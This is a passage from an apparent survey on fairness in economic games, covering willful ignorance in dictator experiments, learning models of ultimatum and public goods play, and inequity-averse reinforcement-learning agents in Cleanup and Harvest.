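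The claim that hidden information should make no difference assumes that people lose nothing by looking. Suppose a dictator in the first experiment follows the Fehr-Schmidt formula and has a beta, the weight on being ahead, of 0.25. When the payoffs are visible, she chooses the fair option, as does anyone with a beta above 0.2. In Fehr and Schmidt's illustrative population, 70 percent of people have a beta that high, close to the 74 percent who chose the fair option in the experiment.

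When the payoffs are hidden, choosing the $6 option without looking is worth $5.25 on average to a person with a beta of 0.25, and looking first is worth $5.375. She gains only 12.5 cents by looking, so a small dislike of clicking might stop her. If everyone with a beta of 0.25 skipped the click, 40 percent would still choose fairly in the conflicting game, close to the 37 percent that Dana, Weber and Kuang observed. The original result on its own is therefore compatible with a preference over payoffs combined with a small dislike of clicking.

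Laziness does not explain Larson and Capra's result, since looking took no more effort than not looking. Grossman and van der Weele report further evidence against laziness in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Many people in their experiments looked at the other person's payoff only after making an ethical decision, and some paid to remain ignorant. The exit experiment is also hard to explain by laziness, because the dictators already had all the information.

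There is good evidence that people's choices change, but not in every population or type of game. Grossman and Hua report experiments that found no effect in Norwegian samples or in trust games.

The weakest step is inferring a concern with image from changed behaviour. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran a version of the hidden-payoff game in which the dictator's payment went to a third person. Nobody could be selfish in that version, so nobody needed an excuse, yet many people still did not look at the hidden payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, between 66 and 81 percent of the avoidance remained. Using data from 6,421 people, Exley and Kessler estimate that image explains less than half as much avoidance as the usual method suggests. That method compares how many people avoid information with how many act selfishly when they have it, so it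 counts confusion and inattention as concern with image.

Another reply is that the averages combine different types of people, most of whom are consistent. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested this by having 878 people make repeated choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. About 61 percent chose generously whether or not they could avoid seeing the charity's payoff, and 19 percent chose selfishly in both cases. Only 17 percent were generous when they could see the payoff and selfish when they could avoid seeing it.

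Even among those who avoided the information, only about a fifth behaved as if they wanted an excuse to be selfish. These people looked at the information when their own money was not at stake, and became selfish only when they could avoid looking. Others avoided it in every task, which suggests inattention, or only in tasks with a difficult trade-off. So a stable payoff preference may describe most people quite well, but it fails for a minority large enough to affect the average.

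A concern with image can also be stable. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research that treats identity as a set of beliefs people hold about their own traits and values and make choices to protect. Someone who always wants to think of herself as fair has a consistent motive, even if it leads her to give money in one game and avoid learning how her choice affects the other player in another.

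Measured traits give this view some support. Regner (2021), in *What's Behind Image?*, found that people more prone to guilt gave more in the ordinary game, but not when they had an excuse, while people more prone to shame gave more when others could identify them. *Do the right thing* describes a game in which people chose between an equal division and an efficient one. People who chose the option that the researchers had labelled morally right were more generous in a separate dictator game, whichever option had that label. They seem to have had a stable wish to do the right thing, and to have taken their idea of what was right partly from the label.

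Some dictators may give because they came to the laboratory to take part in something. In *They Come to Play*, Carpenter, Liati and Vickery removed as many social reasons for giving as they could, and the gifts did not change. Giving correlated strongly with answers to a questionnaire about attention deficit and hyperactivity. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like fairness in the dictator game reflects neither concern for others nor concern about image.

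### What a partner model would miss

An agent could learn from transparent games that 74 percent of people choose fairly, and then deal with people who can avoid knowing how their choices affect it. Suppose the agent can either take a sure $3 or let a person choose between the two options in the conflicting game and receive the recipient's share.

| Share of people who choose fairly | Agent's average payment if it lets the person choose |
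|---|---|
| 74 percent, as when payoffs were visible | $3.96 |
| 58 percent, after the average drop in the meta-analysis | $3.34 |
| 37 percent, as when payoffs were hidden | $2.48 |

The agent expects $3.96, so it lets the person choose. If hiding the payoffs has its average effect, letting the person choose is still the right decision, although the agent earns less than expected. If the effect is as large as in the original experiment, the agent should have taken the $3. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much people use excuses in its particular setting, not just know that they use them.

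A model of a human partner that takes only the payoffs as input makes the same forecast whether or not the person can see them, so more data from transparent games would not correct the error. The designer would need to record what each person knew, what the recipient would find out, and which options the person turned down.

The agent could also misjudge individuals. About 22 percent of tho Pesch and colleagues' participants who chose generously when they could see the consequences chose selfishly when they could avoid seeing them. An agent that has watched someone act generously in the open should allow for a similar chance that the person will act selfishly when there is an excuse.

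Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who divide money, and people deciding whether to refuse it may behave differently. When the recipient would never learn of the game, almost no dividers paid to leave it. But in Yamagishi and colleagues' impunity games, responders refused unfair offers about as often when the proposer would never find out as when the proposer would. These results give an agent some evidence that people are less generous when unobserved, but little reason to expect them to accept worse offers.

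## Learning models of ultimatum behaviour without fairness motives

In the ultimatum game, players who care only about their own earnings, and not about being or appearing fair, can learn by trial and error to make generous offers and to keep rejecting low ones. If people learn their behaviour this way, an agent trained on reward could learn it too under similar conditions.

### Proposers learn faster than responders

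*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) models players who simply repeat what has worked before. In its simplified ultimatum game, two players divide 10. The proposer demands a whole number from 1 to 9 for himself, which leaves the responder at least 1 if she accepts. The responder chooses the highest demand she will accept.

Each player has nine strategies and keeps a number for each, called a propensity. The player picks a strategy at random, with chances that depend on the propensities:

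chance of playing a strategy = its propensity / sum of all nine propensities

After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just used and leaves the other eight propensities unchanged. Players do not need to form beliefs about their partners or know what their partners earn.

Suppose the propensities start out equal and add up to 10, so each is 1.11 and each strategy has an 11 percent chance of being chosen. If a proposer demands 6 and the responder accepts, his propensity to demand 6 rises to 7.11 and the total rises to 16. He now has a 44 percent chance of demanding 6 again. If he demands 9 and the responder refuses, his propensities stay the same.

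A responder's strategy is a limit, the highest demand she will accept. If she accepts a demand of 9, she earns only 1, and the chance that she uses the same limit again rises from 11 to 19 percent. If she accepts a demand of 6, she earns 4, and the chance rises from 11 to 37 percent. When her limit is 6, each deal she accepts therefore makes her more likely to refuse demands of 7, 8 and 9 in future.

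The table gives each player's average earnings while the partner is still choosing at random.

| Proposer's demand, or highest demand the responder accepts | Proposer's average earnings | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.89 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 4.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

A responder who refuses only demands of 9 loses 0.11 a round compared with one who accepts everything. A proposer who demands 9 instead of 5 loses 1.78, or 16 times as much. Proposers therefore stop making high demands before responders have learned to accept them, and responders then rarely see a high demand to learn from.

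Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations from random starting points, in a version where players drop any strategy whose chance of being chosen falls below 1 percent. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was 9 in only five simulations and between 4 and 8 in 89. Demands ended higher in another version, where players keep trying strategies close to the successful ones and gradually forget old results. The most common demand was then 8 or 9 in 92 of 100 simulations after 100,000 rounds, and 9 in all five simulations run for a million rounds. But laboratory players play about ten rounds, and over that span the versions behave much alike.

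The best evidence for the learning rule is that it also matches behaviour in games where people stop being fair. In the market with nine competing proposers and in the best-shot game, where only the larger of two contributions counts, simulated players moved quickly towards the very unequal outcomes that people reach. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion model can explain the market but has trouble with the best-shot game. The learning rule accounts for both without assuming that players care about anything beyond their own payoff.

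The rule also reproduced differences between countries. In experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, the most common first-round demand was half. By the tenth round it had risen to 60 percent in Israel but was still half in Slovenia and the United States. Roth and Erev started simulations from each country's first-round choices. The simulated Israelis were typically demanding 60 percent by about the fourth round, while the simulated Slovenians typically kept demanding half for 1,000 rounds.

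However, those first-round choices came from people and included refusals. The rule explains how behaviour changes with experience much better than why people refuse the first offer they see.

### How far noise can replace a motive

Gale and colleagues modelled large populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. Now and then, a player misreads the game and learns a strategy suited to some other game. They assumed that players make fewer such errors when more is at stake:

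error rate = a × b / (a + stake)

The stake is the difference between what a player's best and worst strategies would earn on average, *b* is the highest possible error rate, and *a* controls how quickly the error rate falls as the stake grows.

If the pie is 40, a = 1 and b = 0.1, and everyone offers 1 and accepts it, then proposers have 39 at stake and responders have 1, so the error rates are 0.25 percent for proposers and 5 percent for responders. When enough responders mistakenly demand more, proposers do better by raising their offers. When play started from an even mix of strategies, the usual offer settled at 9 out of 40 for all 16 combinations of a and b that the researchers tried.

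The result depends on responders making more errors than proposers. When error rates were fixed at 10 percent for proposers and 1 percent for responders, the usual offer was 2. When the rates were reversed, it was 9. Gale and colleagues also warn against reading much into the figure of about 20 percent, which changes with the kinds of errors responders make.

Another model relies on randomness in whom players copy. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) simulated 100 players who had no reputations and did not meet the same partner repeatedly. Players sometimes copied one another and sometimes switched to a random strategy. The chance of copying a given player was proportional to exp(w × that player's average payoff), where w sets how much success matters. If one player's average payoff is higher than another's by half the pie,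 players are only 5 percent more likely to copy the richer one when w is 0.1, but about 148 times as likely when w is 10. With enough randomness, offers averaged 30 to 50 percent of the pie and the lowest acceptable offers averaged 25 to 40 percent.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that most of the generosity in both models comes from how they introduce new strategies. Strategies drawn at random from the whole range average half the pie, so in a population that offers almost nothing, nearly every newcomer is more generous than the existing players. When they limited each change to a small step up or down, average offers and acceptance thresholds fell considerably.

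Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and found qualitatively similar results. The two findings are compatible because small changes can still produce high averages if success matters little enough. But when success does not matter at all, strategies drift across the whole range and average half the pie. A modeller can therefore obtain almost any average between zero and half by adjusting w, so matching the human average is a weak test. Rand and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that the most common strategy in their simulations was also fair, as long as success did not matter too much.

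Other features of the data provide a harder test. When success matters little and new strategies are rare, nearly everyone in a simulated population plays the same way at any given moment, but the population changes drastically over time. Real people differ a good deal within a population, while the averages of different populations differ much less. Akdeniz and van Veelen also show that if refusing never benefits the responder, the lowest acceptable offer should most often be close to zero, with higher thresholds progressively rarer. They report that experiments do not find this pattern. Rand and colleagues note that few experimental studies include these thresholds and that their results disagree, so this evidence is less secure than the averages.

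A simpler simulation suggests that noise among responders can make proposers more generous without making responders stricter. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, varied players' offers and thresholds randomly around their usual values. Offers rose because proposers needed a margin of safety, but the usual thresholds rose only when a refusal had a probability of about 0.8 or more of leading to another try. A responder who earns nothing by refusing has no reason to raise their threshold.

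### Learners that profit from refusing

Refusing a low offer can earn a responder more in later games if other proposers hear about it. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, simulated proposers who could sometimes find out what a responder had accepted before. Proposers who learned that a responder had accepted less than they usually offered would offer that smaller amount. Fair play evolved, even though the same two players never needed to meet twice. Without this information, offers and the minimum amounts responders would accept both fell close to zero.

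To see why a little information is enough, suppose that proposers normally offer 4 out of 10, but some responders would also accept 1. If proposers cannot identify these responders, they offer everyone 4, and insisting on 4 brings no advantage. If proposers sometimes recognize them and offer them only 3 on average, responders who insist on 4 earn 1 more per game. In this two-offer version of the game, a population can still settle on either high or low offers, but random disturbances favour high offers in the long run.

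Refusing can also pay when the same two players keep meeting, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Their programs used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates how valuable each action is in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × (reward + g × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate r controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and g is the weight on future reward. The programs could offer 30, 50 or 80 percent of the pie, and responders chose one of the same three amounts as the minimum they would accept.

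Suppose a responder who has been getting 0.3 refuses once, and the proposer then offers 0.5 from the next round on. She gives up 0.3 now to gain 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor g of 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, so she should refuse. With g at 0.1, they are worth about 0.02, so she should accept. The later gains equal the 0.3 she gives up when g is 0.6.

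Chance partly determines whether the proposer gives in. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, deals that failed disappeared first. Some pairs then settled on an even split because the proposer raised the offer before the responder gave in, and others settled on 30 percent because the responder gave in first. Once a pair had settled, occasionally trying other choices rarely changed its habits.

The outcome also depended on the size of the low offer. Nearly all pairs settled on even splits when the low offer was 10 percent of the pie, compared with about four fifths at 25 percent and about half at 45 percent. Zheng and colleagues compare this pattern to human rejection rates, but the two are only loosely similar. Human rejection rates measure how often people turn down a stranger's offer, while the model's figures describe the habits that regular partners had settled into after 100 million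 rounds, when almost every deal succeeded.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes Q-learners on a two-dimensional grid that reached fairer outcomes than players who copy successful neighbours. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives Q-learners a fairness objective alongside their own payoff. As the pressure to be fair increased, responders' strategies did not move steadily in one direction. Because these learners were given a fairness motive, the study cannot show that fairness arises without one.

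More complex agents can also learn to use refusals. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, neural networks bargained with partners that reciprocated concessions. The networks sometimes forced fairer deals by making threats that would have lowered their own reward if carried out.

Learning models can also predict how people respond to a change in the rules. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) had people make offers to groups, which accepted only if enough members agreed. People made fairer offers when more members had to agree. An earlier simulation with Roth and Erev's learning rule had produced the same effect.

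A proposer has a good selfish reason to behave this way. If each of four responders independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting a low offer, at least one will accept it 99 percent of the time, but all four will do so only 24 percent of the time. The experiment confirms the learning model's prediction, but it does not rule out that some proposers also cared about the group.

### Strangers, experienced players and dictators

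People often refuse low offers from anonymous strangers they will never meet again the first time they play, so they cannot have learned to do this in the experiment. Gale and colleagues, much like Binmore and Swierzbinski, argue that people bring the habit from everyday bargaining, where refusing can protect a reputation or leave someone free to look for a better deal.

This reply is plausible, but it has a lot to explain. A simulated responder must learn by trial that accepting $2 earns $2, whereas a human responder already knows this from the rules. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders also react to details that do not affect their money, such as what else the proposer could have offered. A habit could depend on such details if they mattered in everyday bargaining, but the simple learning rules do not explain how.

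The learning models explain refusals by experienced players more easily. Suppose a responder is offered $1 in one game out of 25 and always refuses it. This habit costs her an average of 4 cents a game, so she has little incentive to change. Gale and colleagues therefore regard persistent refusals as a sign that learning is unfinished. However, their theory is hard to test with ten-round experiments, because it allows for habits that take thousands of rounds to disappear.

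Dictator giving is the hardest behaviour for these models to explain, because a recipient who cannot refuse gives the dictator no reason to be generous. Smaldino, Schank and Miller (2015), in *Evolution of fairness in the dictator game by multilevel selection*, instead explained it through selection that acts on groups as well as individuals. A defender of learning can again argue that people bring habits from outside the experiment. Giving falls steeply when people have an excuse not to give, which fits a habit of protecting one's reputation. But many dictators still gave money when the recipient would never know where it came from.

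### Learning and the decline of contributions

Economists and biologists have a similar dispute about public goods games, where contributions usually start fairly high and fall from round to round. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people contribute if others do and cut back when others contribute less than they hoped. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue instead that players misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that keeping their money earns them more.

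A payoff-based learner would reduce its contributions slowly. In Fehr and Gächter's version, contributing five fewer tokens raises a player's payoff by 3. But if the other three players together contribute ten fewer tokens in the same round, that lowers the player's payoff by 4, leaving the player worse off by 1 despite making the better choice. With such noisy feedback, it can take many rounds to learn that contributing less raises one's payoff.

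In a 2013 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West had some people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players were involved. These people contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group. Concern for others cannot explain contributions by people who did not know that anyone else would benefit.

Defenders of social preferences reply that similar totals can have different causes, and that people in the standard game say they would contribute more if others did. Burton-Chellew and West, with Claire El Mouden, later found that people also matched the contributions of computer players, which cannot benefit from the money. This weakens the evidence that conditional cooperation has a social motive, although people might apply a social habit to a computer without thinking about it.

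Experiments with punishment are harder to explain by payoff-based learning alone. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, whereas a learner that relies only on its past payoffs would have to experience punishment before contributing more. Punishing a free-rider in a group that is about to break up costs the punisher money with no return, so payoff-based learning should make it disappear. Learning may well explain much of the decline in contributions in public goods games without punishment, but these experiments suggest that some players feel anger at free-riders and that players anticipate this anger.

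### Training agents under human conditions

Reward maximizers can avoid misjudging people if they learn under conditions similar to those people learn under. In Roth and Erev's simulations, a population's first-round play was enough to predict its play over the next nine rounds fairly well. A designer could start self-play from people's first-round choices instead of random ones, which would require far less human data than recording long series of games.

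Longer training could undo this, since an agent may train for millions of rounds. In Roth and Erev's version with forgetting, a million rounds brought even stubborn responders to accept offers of almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues' programs kept their even splits for much longer, but they had regular partners and could profit from a refusal. A designer who wants human-like refusals to survive training therefore has to consider the learning algorithm and whether partners remember each other.

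An agent that learned to refuse low offers because refusing increased its reward could also behave differently from people when conditions change. If its training included many anonymous one-off games, and it could tell them apart from repeated ones, it would learn to accept low offers from strangers while still refusing them from regular partners. People often refuse low offers from both. On the learning account, an agent would do the same only if anonymous one-off games were as rare in its training as they are in ordinary life, or if it could not recognize them.

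## Simulations with inequity-averse learning agents

Designers can write a dislike of inequality into an agent's reward instead of relying on training conditions to produce fair behaviour. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the Fehr-Schmidt formula for agents that learn by trial and error in a simple video game. Most later designs build on this work or are compared with it.

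### Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only a 15-by-15 square around itself, and every apple an agent collects is worth one point.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste in a separate river slows their growth. Each game starts with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent that leaves the field to clean the river gets no reward for cleaning, and any agent can eat the apples that grow as a result. Each agent therefore does best by waiting in the field while others clean, but if they all wait, no apples grow. This makes Cleanup a public goods game in which contributing takes time and skill.

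Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance at each step is 5 percent with three or more apples nearby, 2 percent with two, and 0.5 percent with one. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a point and destroys the patch for everyone.

In both games an agent can also fire a beam that fines another player. A successful fine takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the target.

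### Putting inequity aversion into the reward

The Fehr-Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but agents in these games earn points at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, comparing their rewards step by step would count two inequalities between players who have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

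smoothed reward = f × previous smoothed reward + reward at this step

The number f, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly past earnings fade. At every step, each agent then learns from this adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead)

The averages cover all the other players and use the smoothed rewards. Hughes and colleagues informally call the alpha term envy and the beta term guilt, though both are only penalties in a training signal.

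Smoothing increases the effect of the weights, because the penalty applies at every step until the gap fades. Suppose f is 0.9 and an agent eats one apple while the others eat nothing. Its lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10. With a beta of 0.05, the total guilt is 0.5, half the value of the apple. If f is 0.97, the leads add up to about 33 and the guilt to about 1.7, so the agent would be better off not eating. A beta of 0.05 in this game can therefore be a stronger motive than the beta of 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt gave the most generous people in their illustrative population.

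### What guilt and envy achieved

In both games, agents with neither penalty failed to cooperate. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents succeeded. Two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it, and envy did not help.

In Harvest the results were nearly reversed. Guilt helped slightly when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. The groups ate far more apples than their final scores suggest, since the fines destroyed a large part of what they earned.

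A rough calculation helps explain why guilt works only if enough agents have it. Suppose free-riding earns an agent one point more than cooperating in the short term. A guilty free-rider is ahead only of the cooperators, so its penalty is the guilt weight multiplied by the share of the group that cooperates. With a weight of 2, cooperating becomes the better choice once more than half the group does it, but with a weight below 1, it never does. A single envious agent doesn't depend on the others in this way, because its fines reduce the reward for overharvesting whatever the other agents' preferences.

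One envious agent can deter overharvesting in Harvest, but in some versions of the game several can leave the group much worse off. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with a different learning algorithm and put seven of them in a version of Harvest with the same price for fines. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total score averaged −1,935, far below that of agents with no social motive.

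### Penalties that arrive at the right time

Inequity aversion changes what the agents try to maximize and also makes the task easier to learn. The harm from eating the last apple in a patch comes many steps later, after the agent has taken many other actions. Learning algorithms are bad at working out which action caused a result after a long delay, a problem called credit assignment. Guilt penalizes the agent soon after it pulls ahead, and an envious neighbour fines it while it is still overharvesting.

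Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. The agents had the same preferences as before, but the penalties no longer coincided with the behaviour that caused them. With the delay, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest.

The test is good evidence that timing matters, and it also shows how the agents differ from people. A human responder knows from the rules what refusing an offer will cost, so inequity aversion only has to explain her choice. In the simulations, much of the benefit of inequity aversion comes from helping agents learn how the game works.

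### How much of the human pattern was built in

Some of the humanlike behaviour follows directly from the reward. Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in small versions of the dictator game, with two players in separate rooms. Guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples, and envious agents pressed one that removed apples from a player who had more, although neither gained apples by doing so. An agent penalized for being ahead will give something away if it learns properly, so these tests mainly confirm that the training worked.

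The group behaviour is more informative, because nobody programmed two agents to become cleaners or one to become a police officer, and the formula does not specify that guilt suits one game and envy the other. But several of the designers' choices made these results more likely.

The researchers tried many values for the weights and kept the ones that worked best, an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. This alpha is 100 times the beta, whereas some of the people Blanco and colleagues measured had a beta higher than their alpha.

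Spending one point on punishment also takes away 50 of the target's points in these games, whereas one token takes away three in most of the laboratory experiments. In a group of five, an alpha of 5 means that each point by which another player is ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 1.25 at every step. If one player is a single point ahead and the others are well behind, the agent gains immediately by giving up 1 point to fine the leader. Punishment under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that the agents are as willing to punish as humans are.

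The agents could also see every player's smoothed reward at every step, even for players outside their field of view. People in a public goods experiment often have similar information, because the experimenter shows it to them. Outside such experiments, people rarely know what others earn.

Finally, the agents played only with each other. Hughes and colleagues describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable", which seems to follow from the formula. An agent that feels guilt but no envy loses nothing when someone else earns more, so it would have no reason to object if a person joined the group and only ate apples.

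### Why a free-rider would not punish a contributor

People who contribute little sometimes pay to punish those who contribute more. Inequity aversion rules this out for the player who earns most. Suppose again that three players contribute all 20 tokens and one contributes nothing, so the three contributors earn 24 each and the fourth player earns 44.

No one has more tokens than the free-rider, so alpha doesn't affect its utility. It has 44 tokens, 20 more than each contributor, so its utility is 44 − 20β. Suppose it pays one token to take three from one contributor. The free-rider then has 43 tokens, and the contributors have 21, 24 and 24. Its lead over the target grows to 22, while its lead over each of the others shrinks to 19. The three leads still add up to 60, so its utility falls by one, to 43 − 20β.

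Other prices do not change the conclusion. If a fine costs 1 and removes k in a group of n players, a free-rider who is well ahead of everyone changes its utility by:

−1 + β × (1 − k / (n − 1))

The result is always negative because β is below one in the Fehr-Schmidt model. In Cleanup, where k = 50 and n = 5, it is −1 − 11.5β, which is negative however strong the guilt is. Thöni (2013) proves more generally in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* that a player with the highest earnings never punishes.

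The model does allow one kind of antisocial punishment. In an example by Thöni with the same payoffs, two of the three contributors are strongly averse to inequality and the third is selfish. If the first two punish only the free-rider, they can bring everyone to 20 except the third contributor, who did not pay to punish and still has 24. They do better by punishing that contributor a little too, so that all four end with 19. This counts as antisocial because the target contributed as much as the punishers, but it happens only alongside punishment of someone richer.

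Most real cases look different. Thöni examined 720 decisions from an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, 105 of which included antisocial punishment. In three quarters of those 105, the punisher did not punish any free-rider. Players with the highest earnings in their group, who should never punish, accounted for 78 percent of the income that antisocial punishment destroyed. In the data from 16 cities, top earners punished antisocially in every city, and more heavily than other players in 14 of them.

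*Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* reports a similar reversal in a simpler task, where people could pay to destroy someone else's money. They destroyed more when they were ahead than when they were behind, but the effect reversed when the researchers described the same choices as creating money. A formula based only on payoffs cannot explain this reversal.

Thöni's calculations also complicate the idea that people punish for status. A punisher gains two tokens relative to the target but loses one relative to each of the other two players, so someone who cares equally about all three comparisons gains nothing overall. The status explanation works only if the punisher cares most about beating the target.

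An inequity-averse learning agent might still fine contributors by accident, or because doing so raised its later reward. But its reward has no term for revenge, and if it expects others to share its preferences, it will not expect a free-rider to fine it for contributing.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced envy and guilt with a single target for how rewards should divide. Psychologists call such a target a social value orientation, and the researchers expressed it as an angle:

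reward angle = arctan(average reward of others / own reward)

An agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target. A target of 0 degrees is selfish, a target of 45 degrees is met when others earn as much as the agent on average, and a target of 90 degrees is purely altruistic. If an agent earns 10 and the others average 5, the angle is about 27 degrees, which is 18 degrees below the angle for an equal split.

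The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Agents had the same target in some populations and varied targets in others. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same amount.

| Population | Harvest, total reward | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
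|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 degrees | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45 degrees | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90 degrees | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75 degrees | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups of agents that all wanted equality produced almost nothing in Cleanup, perhaps because a group in which nobody gets any apples is already equal. Groups made up only of altruists produced more but shared it unequally, since most of them cleaned while a few collected the apples. Mixed populations avoided this split, and agents with higher targets cleaned more.

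The variety is realistic, because people also differ in how much they care about others. The level of altruism is less realistic. A target of 75 degrees is met when others earn nearly four times as much as the agent, whereas even the generous dictators in laboratory experiments mostly give away no more than half the money.

The selfish agents had no social motive for costly punishment. Early in training, they fined one another so often that their scores were negative. They soon learned to stop fining, but they never learned to cooperate.

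### Unequal roles and hidden rewards

Many later agents were designed to produce more apples and divide them more fairly. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with fairness and applied both to agents' expected future rewards. Their agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) shows the problem with maximizing total reward alone. When four agents were trained to do this in Cleanup, one mostly cleaned while another took over the apples. A method that also adjusted for fairness left the poorest agent better off.

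Equal earnings are a poor measure of fair behavior when players have different opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 1.5 points per apple and half 0.5. The low earners fell behind however they behaved. With inequity aversion, the low earners received penalties so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a social value orientation, the low earners appeared to aim their beams at the high earners. In this version of the game, a beam removed its target from play for 25 steps.

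In the laboratory game, inequity aversion protects contributors because they are poorer than free-riders. An important exception to this free-rider calculation arises when a cooperative player is richer for some other reason, because the same motive then makes that player a target. Demir and colleagues removed this targeting by measuring each agent's smoothed reward against its own highest and lowest so far. To use this method with people, an agent would need to know what each person could have earned.

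Other designs don't assume that agents can see everyone's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn which events reward it, then watch the others and estimate what it would have earned in their place. They also added an estimate of future earnings, so that an agent cleaning the river no longer seemed poor when apples were about to grow. In Cleanup with five agents, each agent then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent did when agents saw true rewards.

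The method failed when agents saw only the area around themselves, as in the original games. Their reward estimates remained accurate, but errors in their estimates of future earnings made them react to inequalities that did not exist. Applying the method to people raises a more basic problem, because an agent that judges others by its own reward would see a responder who refuses $2 as having simply lost $2, and would miss whatever made refusing worthwhile to her.

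Cleanup is also still hard for much more capable systems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in open-ended versions of these dilemmas, and none fully resolved either one. One agent explained that it could focus on harvesting because others would clean.

### Tests with people

For years, researchers studied cooperation in Cleanup without checking how people play it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports how groups of five people played. The groups cooperated when players could identify each other and see how much each had cleaned, but failed to cooperate when players were anonymous.

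The researchers think inequity-averse agents and agents with a social value orientation are very unlikely to show this difference, because their behavior depends on rewards and not on recognizing individuals. People who cooperated also took turns cleaning, whereas the guilty agents from 2018 settled on two regular cleaners. Either kind of group can keep the river clean, so a high score alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

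Hughes, Zhu and colleagues built a new agent that is penalized for having a worse reputation for cleaning than its peers and, to a lesser extent, for being taken advantage of. It reproduced both the effect of anonymity and the turn-taking. The effect of anonymity was partly built in, since an agent motivated by reputation has little reason to clean when nobody can identify it. The turn-taking is stronger evidence, because the agents could have divided the work in other ways.

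Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also review a simulation that tested whether such motives could arise without a designer. In Cleanup, altruistic motives did not evolve when each agent's reproductive success depended only on its own reward, but they could evolve when it depended on the whole group.

In these experiments, people played with people and agents with agents. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies with 501 participants in which people played with agents. A person and an agent collected coins of two colours. Each coin earned the collector one point, but in the first study the partner lost two points when the coin was the partner's colour. Some agents were selfish, with a target of 0 degrees, and others were prosocial, with a target of 45 degrees.

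People preferred the prosocial agents and rated them as much warmer. These warmth ratings predicted people's preferences better than the points they had earned with each agent. In the third study, participants could play a second round with the same agent or alone, and they were more likely to stay with an agent they had found warm.

Some participants took advantage of the prosocial agents. One admitted stealing coins from an agent "because it was easy" and feeling bad about it. This fits the earlier warning that guilty agents are exploitable, but it also suggests that people's own guilt may limit how much they exploit them. The selfish agents made people angry, and one participant wrote that they wanted to erase the agent from the game. The participant had no way to fine it, so the study cannot show how either kind of agent would respond to people who could pay to punish it.

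## Self-play agents in Diplomacy and negotiation with people

Researchers have tested several self-play agents in games of the board game *Diplomacy* with people, who can retaliate against an agent that treats them badly.

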